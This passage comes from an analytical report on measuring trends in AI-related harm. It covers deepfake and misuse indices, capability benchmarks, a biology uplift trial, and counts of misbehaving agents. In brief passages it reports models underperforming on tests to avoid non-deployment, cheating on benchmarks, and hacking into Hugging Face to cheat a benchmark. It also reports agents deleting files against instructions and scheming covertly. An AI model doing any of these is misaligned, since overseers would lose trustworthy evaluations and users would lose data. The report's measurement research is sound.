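The paper links the March 2022 jump to the "mainstream release" of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, so neither can explain it. Their release dates better fit the raw counts, which stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Abraham and colleagues treat the earlier date as a success of their method, because it detected a change before the raw counts showed one. Without the proposed cause, the earlier date could just as well be an artefact of the model.

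The paper's own sensitivity tests also move the date:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the lasting rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 24-month half-life | March 2022 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| 24-month half-life, repeated in the sensitivity test | September 2021 |
| Algorithm allowed to find more breaks | January 2023 |

The third row is odd because it has the same half-life and penalty setting as the main analysis but a different result. In the version with more breaks, average risk from October 2021 to December 2022 was exactly the same as from 2017 to mid-2020, so deepfake risk did not jump until 2023 in that version.

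The paper has very little data before the supposed break. Its averages imply about 14 incidents in the first 60 months, so most months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so the low risk in those years depends on how the analysis handled the empty months. The smooth curve also already includes a rising trend, so the risk measure shows only departures from it. If incidents jumped suddenly, a smooth curve could not follow the jump, and the mismatch alone would create a period of low measured risk followed by a high one.

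GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect programmers' interest in projects and don't count people who use a commercial app or website. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, which makes its highest month ten times its lowest no matter how fast the stars grew. Incidents rose about 66-fold, from 0.2 a month in the earliest period to 13.2 in 2025. If the stars had grown a hundredfold, incidents per star would have fallen, but incidents per unit of the index would still have risen more than sixfold.

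The denominator matters just as much at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the database recorded more deepfake incidents per month than ever, yet the risk measure was back near its long-term average because the index in the denominator had grown so much. One of the paper's classification schemes labels those months "Rare Mitigated". The researchers leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the incidents.

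Their claims about policy are weaker still. They found that risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its deepfake rules in August 2020, and rose significantly after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019. Each test compared the three months before an event with the three months after. At the time, there was less than one incident every three months on average, so neither result is evidence that a policy worked or backfired.

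The defensible claim is that the database records far more deepfake incidents since 2023 than before. Every version of the analysis finds a period with fewer recorded incidents followed by one with more. The series can only place the change between late 2021 and early 2023, and it cannot show whether each use of a deepfake tool became more likely to cause harm.

### The insurance index

Trout and colleagues' ratio of incidents to use combines several of these proxies. The incident measure averages four series: AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The two companies' series include banned accounts, moderation actions and reports to NCMEC. The usage measure averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that AI models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. With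 2023 set to 1, incidents reached 3.77 in 2025 and use reached 19.26, so the ratio fell by over 80%.

According to the report, press attention, detection spending and changes in companies' criteria for violations all affect indirect measures of misuse, and lawsuits depend on the legal market as well as on harm. Measures of usage also have problems, because newer models process much more text for small gains in performance and Google now includes AI in ordinary searches.

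Trout and colleagues think the true ratio fell even further than they report, because company figures include harms that the company prevented, which inflates the incident index. But the index measures growth, so a constant share of prevented harms would cancel out. The true ratio would have fallen further only if prevented harms grew faster than harms that occurred. That may have happened as detection improved, but nobody has measured it.

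Leaving out ChatGPT's weekly users raises the 2025 usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, or by 74%, but removing one of five series from a simple average can raise it by at most 25%. The discrepancy may come from how the averaging handles series with no 2023 data. The ratio falls either way, but its exact size is not very reliable.

The report's best comparison takes both numbers from one company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by only about 12%. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Improved detection could have hidden a larger fall at OpenAI, as the report suggests, or the full index could overstate the fall because it divides one company's bans by another company's growth. AI use has clearly grown faster than recorded incidents, but the index is too mixed to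 show whether misuse per user is falling.

### Checks for each proxy

Each of these proxies would be easier to interpret with a suitable denominator and a check by someone who does not control the count.

| Proxy | How it can rise without more harm | Denominator it needs | Best independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked reports to NCMEC | A company scans more files or accepts weaker matches; a law requires more reports | Files scanned, by company | Human review of a random sample of reports |
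| AI-made images found by the IWF | Analysts search more websites | Websites or hours searched | Repeated searches of the same sites |
| Fraud complaints to the FBI | More victims complain or suspect AI | People whom scammers approached | Household survey of attempts and losses |
| Account bans | Stricter rules or earlier bans | Active accounts | Outside audit of randomly chosen accounts |
| Threat reports | More investigators, or more willingness to publish | Cases investigated | Police or rival companies' evidence on the same groups |
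| Breach reports | More organisations contribute data | Attempted attacks, including failures | Confidential reports from banks to regulators |
| Content removals | Bulk deletions, new rules or better detectors | All content or views | Prevalence sample |
| Deepfake incidents in the news | More press interest | Deepfakes made or seen | Repeated survey of victims |
| Insurance index | Any of the above | Use of the same products | Harm and use figures from the same company |

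## Linking harm to what AI systems can do

Bans, complaints and breach reports arrive only after somebody has tried to cause harm. Testers can measure a model's capabilities before its developer releases it, so rising capability might give an earlier warning. But several other things have to happen before a capable model harms anyone.

| Link | Question | What people can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model help with the harmful task? | Test scores and controlled trials, before release |
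| Access | Who can use it for that purpose? | How often safeguards block test requests; downloads of open models |
| Intent | Who wants to cause this harm? | Very little, apart from criminal cases |
| Attempt | How many people try? | Bans and threat reports, which miss most failures |
| Success | How often does an attempt work? | Controlled trials; little outside them, because failures go unrecorded |
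| Damage | How much do victims lose? | Deaths, injuries, insurance claims, reported losses |

Some harm involves no human intent, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) deletes files it was told to keep. In such cases, the agent's tendency to act against instructions takes the place of human intent.

The links multiply together, like the factors in the count equation. Suppose a new model doubles the chance that an attempted fraud succeeds, while stricter identity checks cut the number of attempts by three quarters. Successful frauds then fall by half, even though capability has risen. Capability can also change other links, since a model that makes attacks cheaper will probably lead to more attempts.

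Capability tests are therefore most informative when the score is low. If a model can't do something an attack requires, nobody can carry out that attack by relying on the model, however many people have access to it. In the essay *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen calls this an inability argument and notes that it gets harder to sustain as models improve. A high score removes one reason for thinking people are safe, but it doesn't show how much harm will follow.

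### Why capability scores make unstable series

Testers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can hardly register further progress. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small on a chart, even though the model now makes a tenth as many mistakes. When a benchmark is saturated, testers correct faulty questions or switch to harder ones, which creates a series break.

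The nonprofit evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was about 2 hours 40 minutes, according to miclchen. The measure has no fixed maximum, but evaluators need ever longer tasks as models improve.

Scores also depend on the tools and effort that testers give a model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that agents can do better if they have more computing power and can attempt a task repeatedly. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If testers gave last year's model one attempt and this year's model ten, a chart could show an eightfold rise between two equally capable models. Testers can remove most of this error by rerunning the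 old model with the new tools and number of attempts.

Models can distort their own scores too. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an experiment in which some models did worse on tests when a high score would have made developers less likely to deploy them. Other models cheat, and METR judged more than 100 solutions from its own tests to be cheating, according to its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The research group Epoch AI describes a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A score obtained this way would be poor evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to test, although the break-in itself was strong evidence of hacking ability.

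### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can test whether a model's knowledge helps people do something in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

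Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

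| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

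The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. A writer could accurately report either that AI made no significant difference or that novices with AI did better at almost every step.

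AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but they helped participants less than those results would suggest. Participants often struggled to get correct answers about DNA assembly, where the models suggested wrong sequences and materials. Novices may also fail to notice a bad answer that an expert would reject. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells. These obstacles explain why benchmark scores poorly predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

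The trial also left out some of the steps that lead to harm. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and the paid volunteers did not have to combine the tasks into a working project. The trial measured only whether the volunteers succeeded, so it could not show how many people would want to make a dangerous virus or would try.

### How a null result could become a trend

The result applies to models from mid-2025. GPT-5 reached participants only on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended. A month after the paper came out, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. Users change too. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, but people with more AI experience might do so routinely. Citing the trial as evidence that current models are harmless extends its result to models and users it did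 not test.

Researchers could measure a trend by repeating the study with the same tasks, equipment, number of sessions and kind of recruit. Each repeat would need a new internet-only group, because websites and students' skills change too. The indicator would be the ratio between the two groups' success rates, since success with AI could rise just because later recruits were better at laboratory work. Adding a third group that used the 2025 models, if they were still available, would help separate the effect of better models from that of better users.

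The success thresholds would also have to stay the same. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. If a later team went back to the original threshold, success rates could fall even if participants did equally well.

A repeat would have to be bigger, with roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling if 6.6% succeed without AI. Detecting a change in AI's effect between two trials would take even more people. Testing cell culture would give a clearer signal with fewer people, but it could saturate like a benchmark. If 55% of people succeed without AI, even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate only 1.8-fold. Progress through all the steps would probably make the best trend indicator, provided researchers fixed the list of steps in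 advance.

### More software flaws and faster attacks

In cybersecurity, people can count real events as well as use tests. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their models to help find and fix flaws in important software before criminals could exploit them.

Epoch AI tracks the results through CVE, a public register of software flaws, using entries from 21 large organisations such as Microsoft, Google and Linux. These organisations published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. The July count was about five times the highest monthly count before the April announcement, which was about 490.

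A software flaw exists from the day a programmer writes it, so a fivefold rise in disclosures is not necessarily a fivefold rise in danger. Disclosure usually comes with a fix, so a surge can mean that defenders are closing holes that attackers might otherwise have found. It can also put people at greater risk for a while, because it shows attackers where to look before everyone has installed the fix. To tell which effect is larger, an analyst would need to know how quickly users install fixes and how often attackers exploit unfixed flaws.

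The count doesn't separate flaws found with AI from the rest, and Epoch AI acknowledges that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. Anthropic says its programme alone has found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the public count excludes those that companies have not yet disclosed. If companies disclose these gradually, the monthly figure could stay high even if nobody found another flaw.

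Later corrections change past counts, as they do in the AI Incident Database. They have already raised the earlier record from about 440 to 490. If they raise the July count similarly, today's fivefold comparison understates the rise.

Evidence about attacks is less precise. In mid-November, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a newsletter by the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported that various attackers were using AI agents to break into systems quickly and at scale through simple, well-understood flaws. Two weeks later it quoted the NCSC's own account that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, and the attackers ran them on cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers.

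In these cases, AI mainly increased the number and speed of attempts. Testing only whether a model could find unknown flaws would have given little warning of these cases. Restricting access to the most capable models would not have prevented them, because cheaper models were good enough.

Counts of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, give some indication of damage. *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026), from the British security company NCC Group, reports 894 cases in July 2026, up 22% from June and the highest monthly figure of the year. But Comparitech's *Ransomware Activity Surged to Near-Record Levels in July* gives 799 attacks for the same month and ranks it second to March. By that count, ransomware was no more common in July than before Anthropic's April announcement, although disclosed flaws had risen fivefold. Neither company counts attacks that used AI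 separately, so AI could still have helped criminals while better defences cancelled out the effect. Even so, the figures show that disclosed flaws are a poor substitute for a count of attacks.

### Counting misbehaviour from public posts

News reports rarely cover cases such as an AI agent ignoring an instruction and deleting somebody's files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for such cases on the social network X, where users often post screenshots of what an agent did. They focused on scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. They also included cases that were covert or involved unintended goals but not both, such as an agent that openly disobeyed.

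The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained suggestive words and had an image or a link to a chat. One language model narrowed these to 183,420 posts. A second scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. Without merging, one story about an agent that deleted a user's emails would have been counted 112 times.

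The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers compared this with two measures of attention:

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

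Incidents therefore grew almost three times as fast as the posts that might have contained them. This is good evidence that a larger volume of complaints did not cause the whole rise. (In the news, the relationship runs the other way: the OECD notes that AI incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news.)

Errors by the language model probably did not cause the rise either. If the model wrongly accepted a constant share of posts, false alarms would have grown only 1.7-fold, along with the number of posts, and made the true rise look smaller. Some of the incidents could still be false alarms, because the researchers checked the model's scores against human judgement on only 52 posts, which is too few to detect a small rate of false alarms among 183,420. About three quarters of the incidents also had the lowest qualifying score, so a slightly stricter reader would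 have rejected many of them.

Growth in use is much harder to rule out. Several popular agents appeared during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source program that can act on a user's email and files, so greater use alone might explain the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for use and that people may also have become more willing to share good evidence. Their data support the claim that reported cases rose, and probably that total cases did too, but not a claim about the rate per task.

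Later figures from the same centre make a steady upward trend doubtful. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 cases for June and 306 for July. That is about 5 a day in June and 10 a day in July, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March. Use of agents probably did not halve between March and June. Agents may have behaved better for a while, or users may have grown tired of posting about such cases.

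The July rise may also reflect publicity, because companies' disclosures of serious incidents were in the news that month. The centre counted 338 cases in the 30 days to August 7, which implies 32 more in the first week of August than in the first eight days of July. Reports were therefore more frequent after the publicity than before it. The news may have prompted people to share their own stories, but a real increase could have produced the same pattern.

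METR lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It chose 18 of them from its own tests as the most interesting after a quick review, and took 21 from reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. Like the companies' threat reports, the list is useful for studying individual cases, but its total depends on what companies choose to publish and what METR happens to find.

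Companies see far more cases than either list contains. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be trivial, and not all are comparable with the cases on X. Company records would also help settle what happened in each case. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have ignored the user or misunderstood the request, and a screenshot often cannot show which. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request.

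### When nothing has happened yet

Analysts hope never to have a series of events to count for the worst harms, such as an epidemic started with AI's help. They can still calculate how high the risk could be if a number of trials have all ended without harm.

If the chance of harm in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, this gives a simple rule:

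**upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 independent tasks and it never tries to switch off its monitoring. The upper bound is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. That sounds reassuring until the agent is in wide use:

| Trials without harm | Upper bound | Harms this would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
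| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bound does not estimate the true rate of harm, which could be zero. It can also fall without anything becoming safer. If testers run 3,000 trials one year and 30,000 the next, and find no harm in either, the bound drops by 90% because they ran more trials. A chart of upper bounds over time mostly shows how much testing was done.

The rule also fails if the trials are not independent. If the 3,000 tasks were 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the testers effectively had 30 trials and an upper bound of about 10%. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and criminals search for weaknesses that testers missed. The bound would also be too low if the testers failed to notice harm that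 occurred during the test.

The rule also does not work for a list of known incidents. METR's 44 cases are not a random sample, and METR points out that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. So although none of the agents on the list managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence, the rule's upper bound of 7% (3 divided by 44) would not be valid.

Calendar years are even less informative. Four years without an AI-assisted epidemic would put the upper bound on the risk at 53% a year (using the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials). That bound holds only if the risk was the same each year, but the models improved throughout.

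### Near misses

When disasters are too rare to show a trend, analysts can count near misses. These are common enough to show a change within months, and people may report them more readily because nobody has been hurt. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and investigators use the near-miss reports to find causes before people die. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that counts of disobedient AI agents could provide a similar warning.

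However, near misses work as a trend indicator only if the ratio of near misses to disasters stays roughly constant. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses in one year, and normally there is one disaster for every 10,000 near misses, so the expected number of disasters is 0.1. The next year there are 500 near misses, but companies have connected their agents to power grids and banks, and there is now one disaster for every 1,000 near misses. The expected number of disasters has risen fivefold to 0.5, even though near misses fell by half.

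AI is likely to have this problem, because both the agents and the jobs people give them change quickly. Most of the harm in the posts on X was minor or reversible, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute to agents working mainly with code and data. They warn against treating this as "a stable baseline". More capable agents might also make fewer clumsy mistakes and become better at hiding the rest. Both changes would lower the count of near misses, but only the first would be an improvement. The ratio can also move the other way, because a safeguard that stops more bad actions at the last moment produces more recorded near misses and fewer disasters.

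Aviation investigators can compare near misses with crashes and update the ratio between the two. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare near misses with, so any ratio for AI is a guess.

Analysts can reduce the problem by grading near misses according to how much stood between them and a disaster. METR sorts its incidents into four tiers based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from ordinary limits on a task to an active human investigation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its own scale for loss of control. Three cases are too few to show a trend. But if serious near misses became more common while minor ones declined, a graded count would show a change that a single total could hide. The grades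 would have to keep the same meaning from year to year. METR already relies on an AI model to score incidents within each tier, so replacing that model could create another break in the series.

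## Designing a monitoring programme that can detect change

A monitoring programme collects the same data in the same way for years, so that anyone who doubts a trend can check it. Analysts can rarely repair a badly designed series, because they can't go back and collect the missing data. The designers first have to decide the smallest change they want to detect, since that determines how much data they need.

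### How many sites a bee survey needs

In *Detecting insect pollinator declines on regional and global scales*, LeBuhn, Droege and colleagues (2013) estimated that 200 to 250 sites, each sampled twice over five years, would be enough to detect declines of 2–5% a year in the number of bees or of bee species. They based this on data from 11 multi-year bee studies, which covered three continents and used seven sampling methods. The programme would cost about $2 million, or $8,000 to $10,000 per site.

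A decline of 2% a year adds up to about 10% over five years, and a decline of 5% a year to 23%. LeBuhn and colleagues estimate that detecting a decline of 1% a year would take more than 300 sites. The number could be far higher, because in simple designs, halving the change to be detected quadruples the sample needed. Fewer sites could detect the same decline after 20 years, when it would add up to 18%, but by then it may be too late to act.

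A much larger dataset can be less useful. A US Geological Survey laboratory has collected more than 99,000 wild bees in Maryland, Delaware and Washington DC. Kammerer, Tooker and Grozinger (2020), in *A long-term dataset on wild bee abundance in Mid-Atlantic United States*, cleaned up the records and judged them "not well suited for assessing temporal trends". The laboratory's main aim was to find out which species lived in the region, so it kept moving to new places. The records with details of the sampling come from 1,225 sites, but collectors sampled each site in an average of only 1.1 different years. In 2014 the laboratory also replaced most of its small traps with larger ones in different colours, so it is hard to tell whether any later change in catches was due to the bees or the traps.

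### What Britain and the European Union chose

The UK Pollinator Monitoring Scheme began in 2017. Its organisers randomly chose 75 one-kilometre squares in England, Scotland and Wales to represent both farmland and semi-natural habitat. Surveyors aim to visit each square four times a year. They leave out bowls of water for six hours to trap insects, and count the insects that visit a small patch of flowers in ten minutes. Members of the public can make the same ten-minute count wherever they like.

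The Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the UK's governments on nature, published the first official results in *Official Statistic in Development on pollinating insect trends* (2026). The table gives changes from 2017 to 2024, or from 2018 for the public counts. An asterisk marks a change too large to attribute to chance.

| | Traps in random squares | Timed counts in random squares | Public timed counts |
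|---|---|---|---|
| All insects | −37%* | −27%* | −1% |
| Hoverflies | −35%* | −26%* | −37%* |
| Bumblebees | −27%* | −28%* | −1% |
| Solitary bees | +21%* | −13% | −20% |
| Honeybees | +8% | +43% | +78%* |

The public made 16,027 counts, almost five times as many as surveyors made in the random squares, and found no overall decline. Half of the public counts were in gardens, while 95% of those in the random squares were in semi-natural or agricultural habitats. Insects may have fared better in gardens, or volunteers may have moved to better flower patches over the years. The public counts cannot show which explanation is right, and Meng's formula implies that more counts of the same kind would not help. The fall in hoverflies is the most secure result because all three surveys found it.

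Trap catches of solitary bees rose while timed counts in the same squares fell, although the fall could be chance. Kammerer and colleagues note that bees are less attracted to traps when real flowers are plentiful nearby. If flowers became scarcer, the traps could catch more bees even if the bee population had not grown. The British analysis adjusts for flowers within two metres of each trap, which only partly solves the problem.

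The honeybee figures show the limits of a small sample. JNCC reports "no change" in honeybee numbers in the timed counts, but the estimate is a rise of 43%. The data are too variable to distinguish that rise from no change, but they do not show that numbers were stable. JNCC also urges caution about all of these trends, because eight years is a short time for insects and 2024 was exceptionally wet in places.

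The EU's scheme has no results yet, because its first assessment period starts on December 16, 2026. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2188* (2025) requires at least 1,820 randomly chosen sites across the member states, from 30 in Malta to 120 in France. Once a month in the flying season, surveyors will walk a fixed one-kilometre route at each site, with separate one-hour walks for bees, hoverflies and butterflies. Countries may not change their sites, routes or light traps during an assessment period unless a site becomes unsuitable or inaccessible. The definition of bees excludes honeybees, so extra hives cannot hide a decline in wild species. But countries can leave out towns, so the results may be a poor guide to the gardens where Britain's volunteers count.

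Randomly chosen sites rarely contain rare species. The regulation therefore requires surveyors to visit known locations of critically endangered species every year and record whether each species is present.

The Commission also fixed the formula for its main indicator in advance, but the formula can turn weak evidence into a high probability. For each of four insect groups, analysts will calculate separate probabilities that abundance and diversity are rising. They will then convert these eight probabilities to odds, multiply the odds, and convert the product back to a probability. Suppose each of the eight is 60%, which is weak evidence. The odds are 1.5 each, their product is 25.6, and the indicator is 96%. The regulation describes this number as the probability that abundance and diversity are increasing across all groups. If the eight trends were independent, the chance that all of them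 were rising would be 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. They are unlikely to be independent, since one warm summer can help bees, butterflies and moths alike.

### Applying these choices to AI

Unlike bee researchers, a chatbot company can list everything it wants to study, in this case its conversations, and sample them at random. Few other organisations could do this, and the operators of incident databases certainly can't. The sample should be spread over the whole year. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o overly flattering, which a sample drawn each January would have missed. Analysts could trace a change to its cause if the company recorded the model version, the developer's standing instructions and the available tools for each sampled conversation.

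Fixed sites have their equivalent in a panel of hospitals or schools that report every year. Schools differ from one another for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and following the same schools removes most of that variation from the trend. With *n* schools in each year, the formula is:

**variance of the measured change = 2σ² × (1 − r) / n**

Here σ² is the variance of the harm rate between schools, and *r* is the correlation between the same school's rates in the two years. If researchers draw new schools each year, *r* is zero. If they keep the same schools and *r* is 0.8, then 40 schools measure the change as precisely as 200 newly drawn ones. A panel could track harms that build up too slowly to make the news, such as dependence on chatbots. But its members may change their behaviour because they know someone is watching, and some will drop out. Replacing a small part of the panel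 at random each year limits both problems, but makes the measurement of change somewhat less precise.

Monitors should also record how much effort they spent looking, even when they found nothing. In half of the British public counts nobody saw an ordinary fly, and those zeros are part of the data. An AI panel could do the same by having every school report each month the number of pupils using AI, the staff hours spent looking for problems and the number of harms found, even if that number is zero. Without the zeros, nobody could tell whether a school had found no harms or had forgotten to reply.

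When a method has to change, the old and new versions should run side by side for a while. If the American laboratory had set both kinds of trap at the same sites for a season, it could have measured how much more the new ones caught. An AI company can do this more easily by running two classifiers (programs that sort conversations into harmful and harmless) on the same conversations. Suppose the old classifier flags 0.15% of them and the new one flags 0.20%. If the new one flags 0.18% a year later, that corresponds to about 0.135% on the old scale, so the rate has fallen. A reader who compared 0.18% with the old 0.15% would wrongly conclude that it had risen. The conversion is reliable only while the mix of conversations stays similar, so the company needs to repeat the comparison from time to time.

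Some harms, such as money lost to a cloned voice, leave no trace in company records. For these, researchers can ask a random sample of households the same questions every year, including whether anyone tried and failed to scam them. The answers measure both harm and exposure, and they don't depend on who complains to the police. The survey would still measure fraud better than AI's part in it, because victims may not recognise a fake.

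### How many conversations to check

Suppose 0.15% of conversations are harmful and a company wants to know whether a new safeguard has reduced this to 0.12%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when nothing has changed, and aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of conversations needed in each period is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

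Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 0.0015 and 0.0012, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations per period.

A sample of that size would contain about 353 harmful conversations in the first period and 282 in the second. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 25, so a difference of 71 is unlikely to be due to chance. In a sample of 10,000, the expected counts would be 15 and 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting a halving of the harm rate would take only about 31,000 conversations per period, while detecting a fall of a tenth would take almost a million.

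These figures assume that conversations are independent. If the sample included five conversations from each user, and users who had one harmful conversation often had another, the sample might need to be twice as large. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this, but it measures something closer to the share of users affected than the share of conversations that are harmful. Subgroups also need separate samples. If teenagers had 5% of conversations, a sample of 235,000 would include about 18 harmful ones involving teenagers, which is far too few to detect a trend.

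Household surveys of fraud can be smaller because fraud is more common. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% in the share of households that lost money to fraud would still take about 13,800 households a year, more than most opinion polls reach.

Reading 235,000 conversations at a minute each would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. A classifier is faster but makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. Harmless conversations are so much more common that nearly half of the flags would be false alarms. If the true share of harmful conversations fell by 20%, the flagged share would fall by only 11%, from 0.220% to 0.196%.

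| Method | Conversations sampled per period | Conversations people read per period |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 235,000 | 235,000 |
| Classifier alone | 567,000 | 0 |
| Classifier, then people check every flag | 294,000 | About 600 |

The third method is the best value. It removes the false alarms if the human readers are accurate, and it exposes few private conversations. It also protects the trend from changes in the classifier's false-alarm rate. With the classifier alone, a rise in that rate from 0.100% to 0.124% would hide the entire improvement.

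Human checks of flagged conversations cannot reveal the cases the classifier missed. If the classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations in one period and 64% in the next, the recorded rate would fall by a fifth with no change in harm. Reading unflagged conversations at random is a slow way to find these cases, since they would make up only about three in 10,000. A quicker check is to run the classifier in each period on a fixed set of known harmful conversations, plus recent examples because the way people talk to chatbots changes.

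### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and release them. They later make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, can estimate how many cases are missing from two lists. If list A has *a* cases, list B has *b*, and *m* cases are on both, then:

**estimated total = a × b / m**

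Suppose a hospital register lists 100 people harmed by an AI product, a household survey finds 80, and 20 people are on both lists. The survey found 20 of the 100 registered cases, so it seems to find about a fifth of all cases. If its 80 cases are a fifth of the total, the total is 400. The two lists contain 160 different people, so an estimated 240 harmed people are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor because both rely on news reports. Suppose 400 harms occur in a year and journalists cover 100 of them. If one database records 60 of those, the other records 50, and they otherwise select cases independently, 30 will be in both. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of harms journalists covered and leaves out the other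 300. If journalists covered 200 harms the next year, the estimate would double even if the total stayed at 400.

If the lists tend to contain the same cases, the estimate will be too low, so it may still serve as a minimum. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If an analyst failed to recognise half of the 20 people on both the hospital and survey lists, perhaps because of misspelled names, the estimate would double to 800. Missed matches are a serious risk with incident databases, which define and merge events differently.

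Hospital records and household surveys are a better pair, though severe injuries are more likely to appear in both. Analysts can reduce that problem by estimating severe and mild cases separately. A third list, such as insurance claims, would let them test for some kinds of dependence between the lists, but they could never rule out a group of cases that cannot appear on any of them.

### What the reporting laws will provide

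Governments can compel companies to hand over data that outsiders could not collect. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | Who must report | Status | What gets published |
|---|---|---|---|
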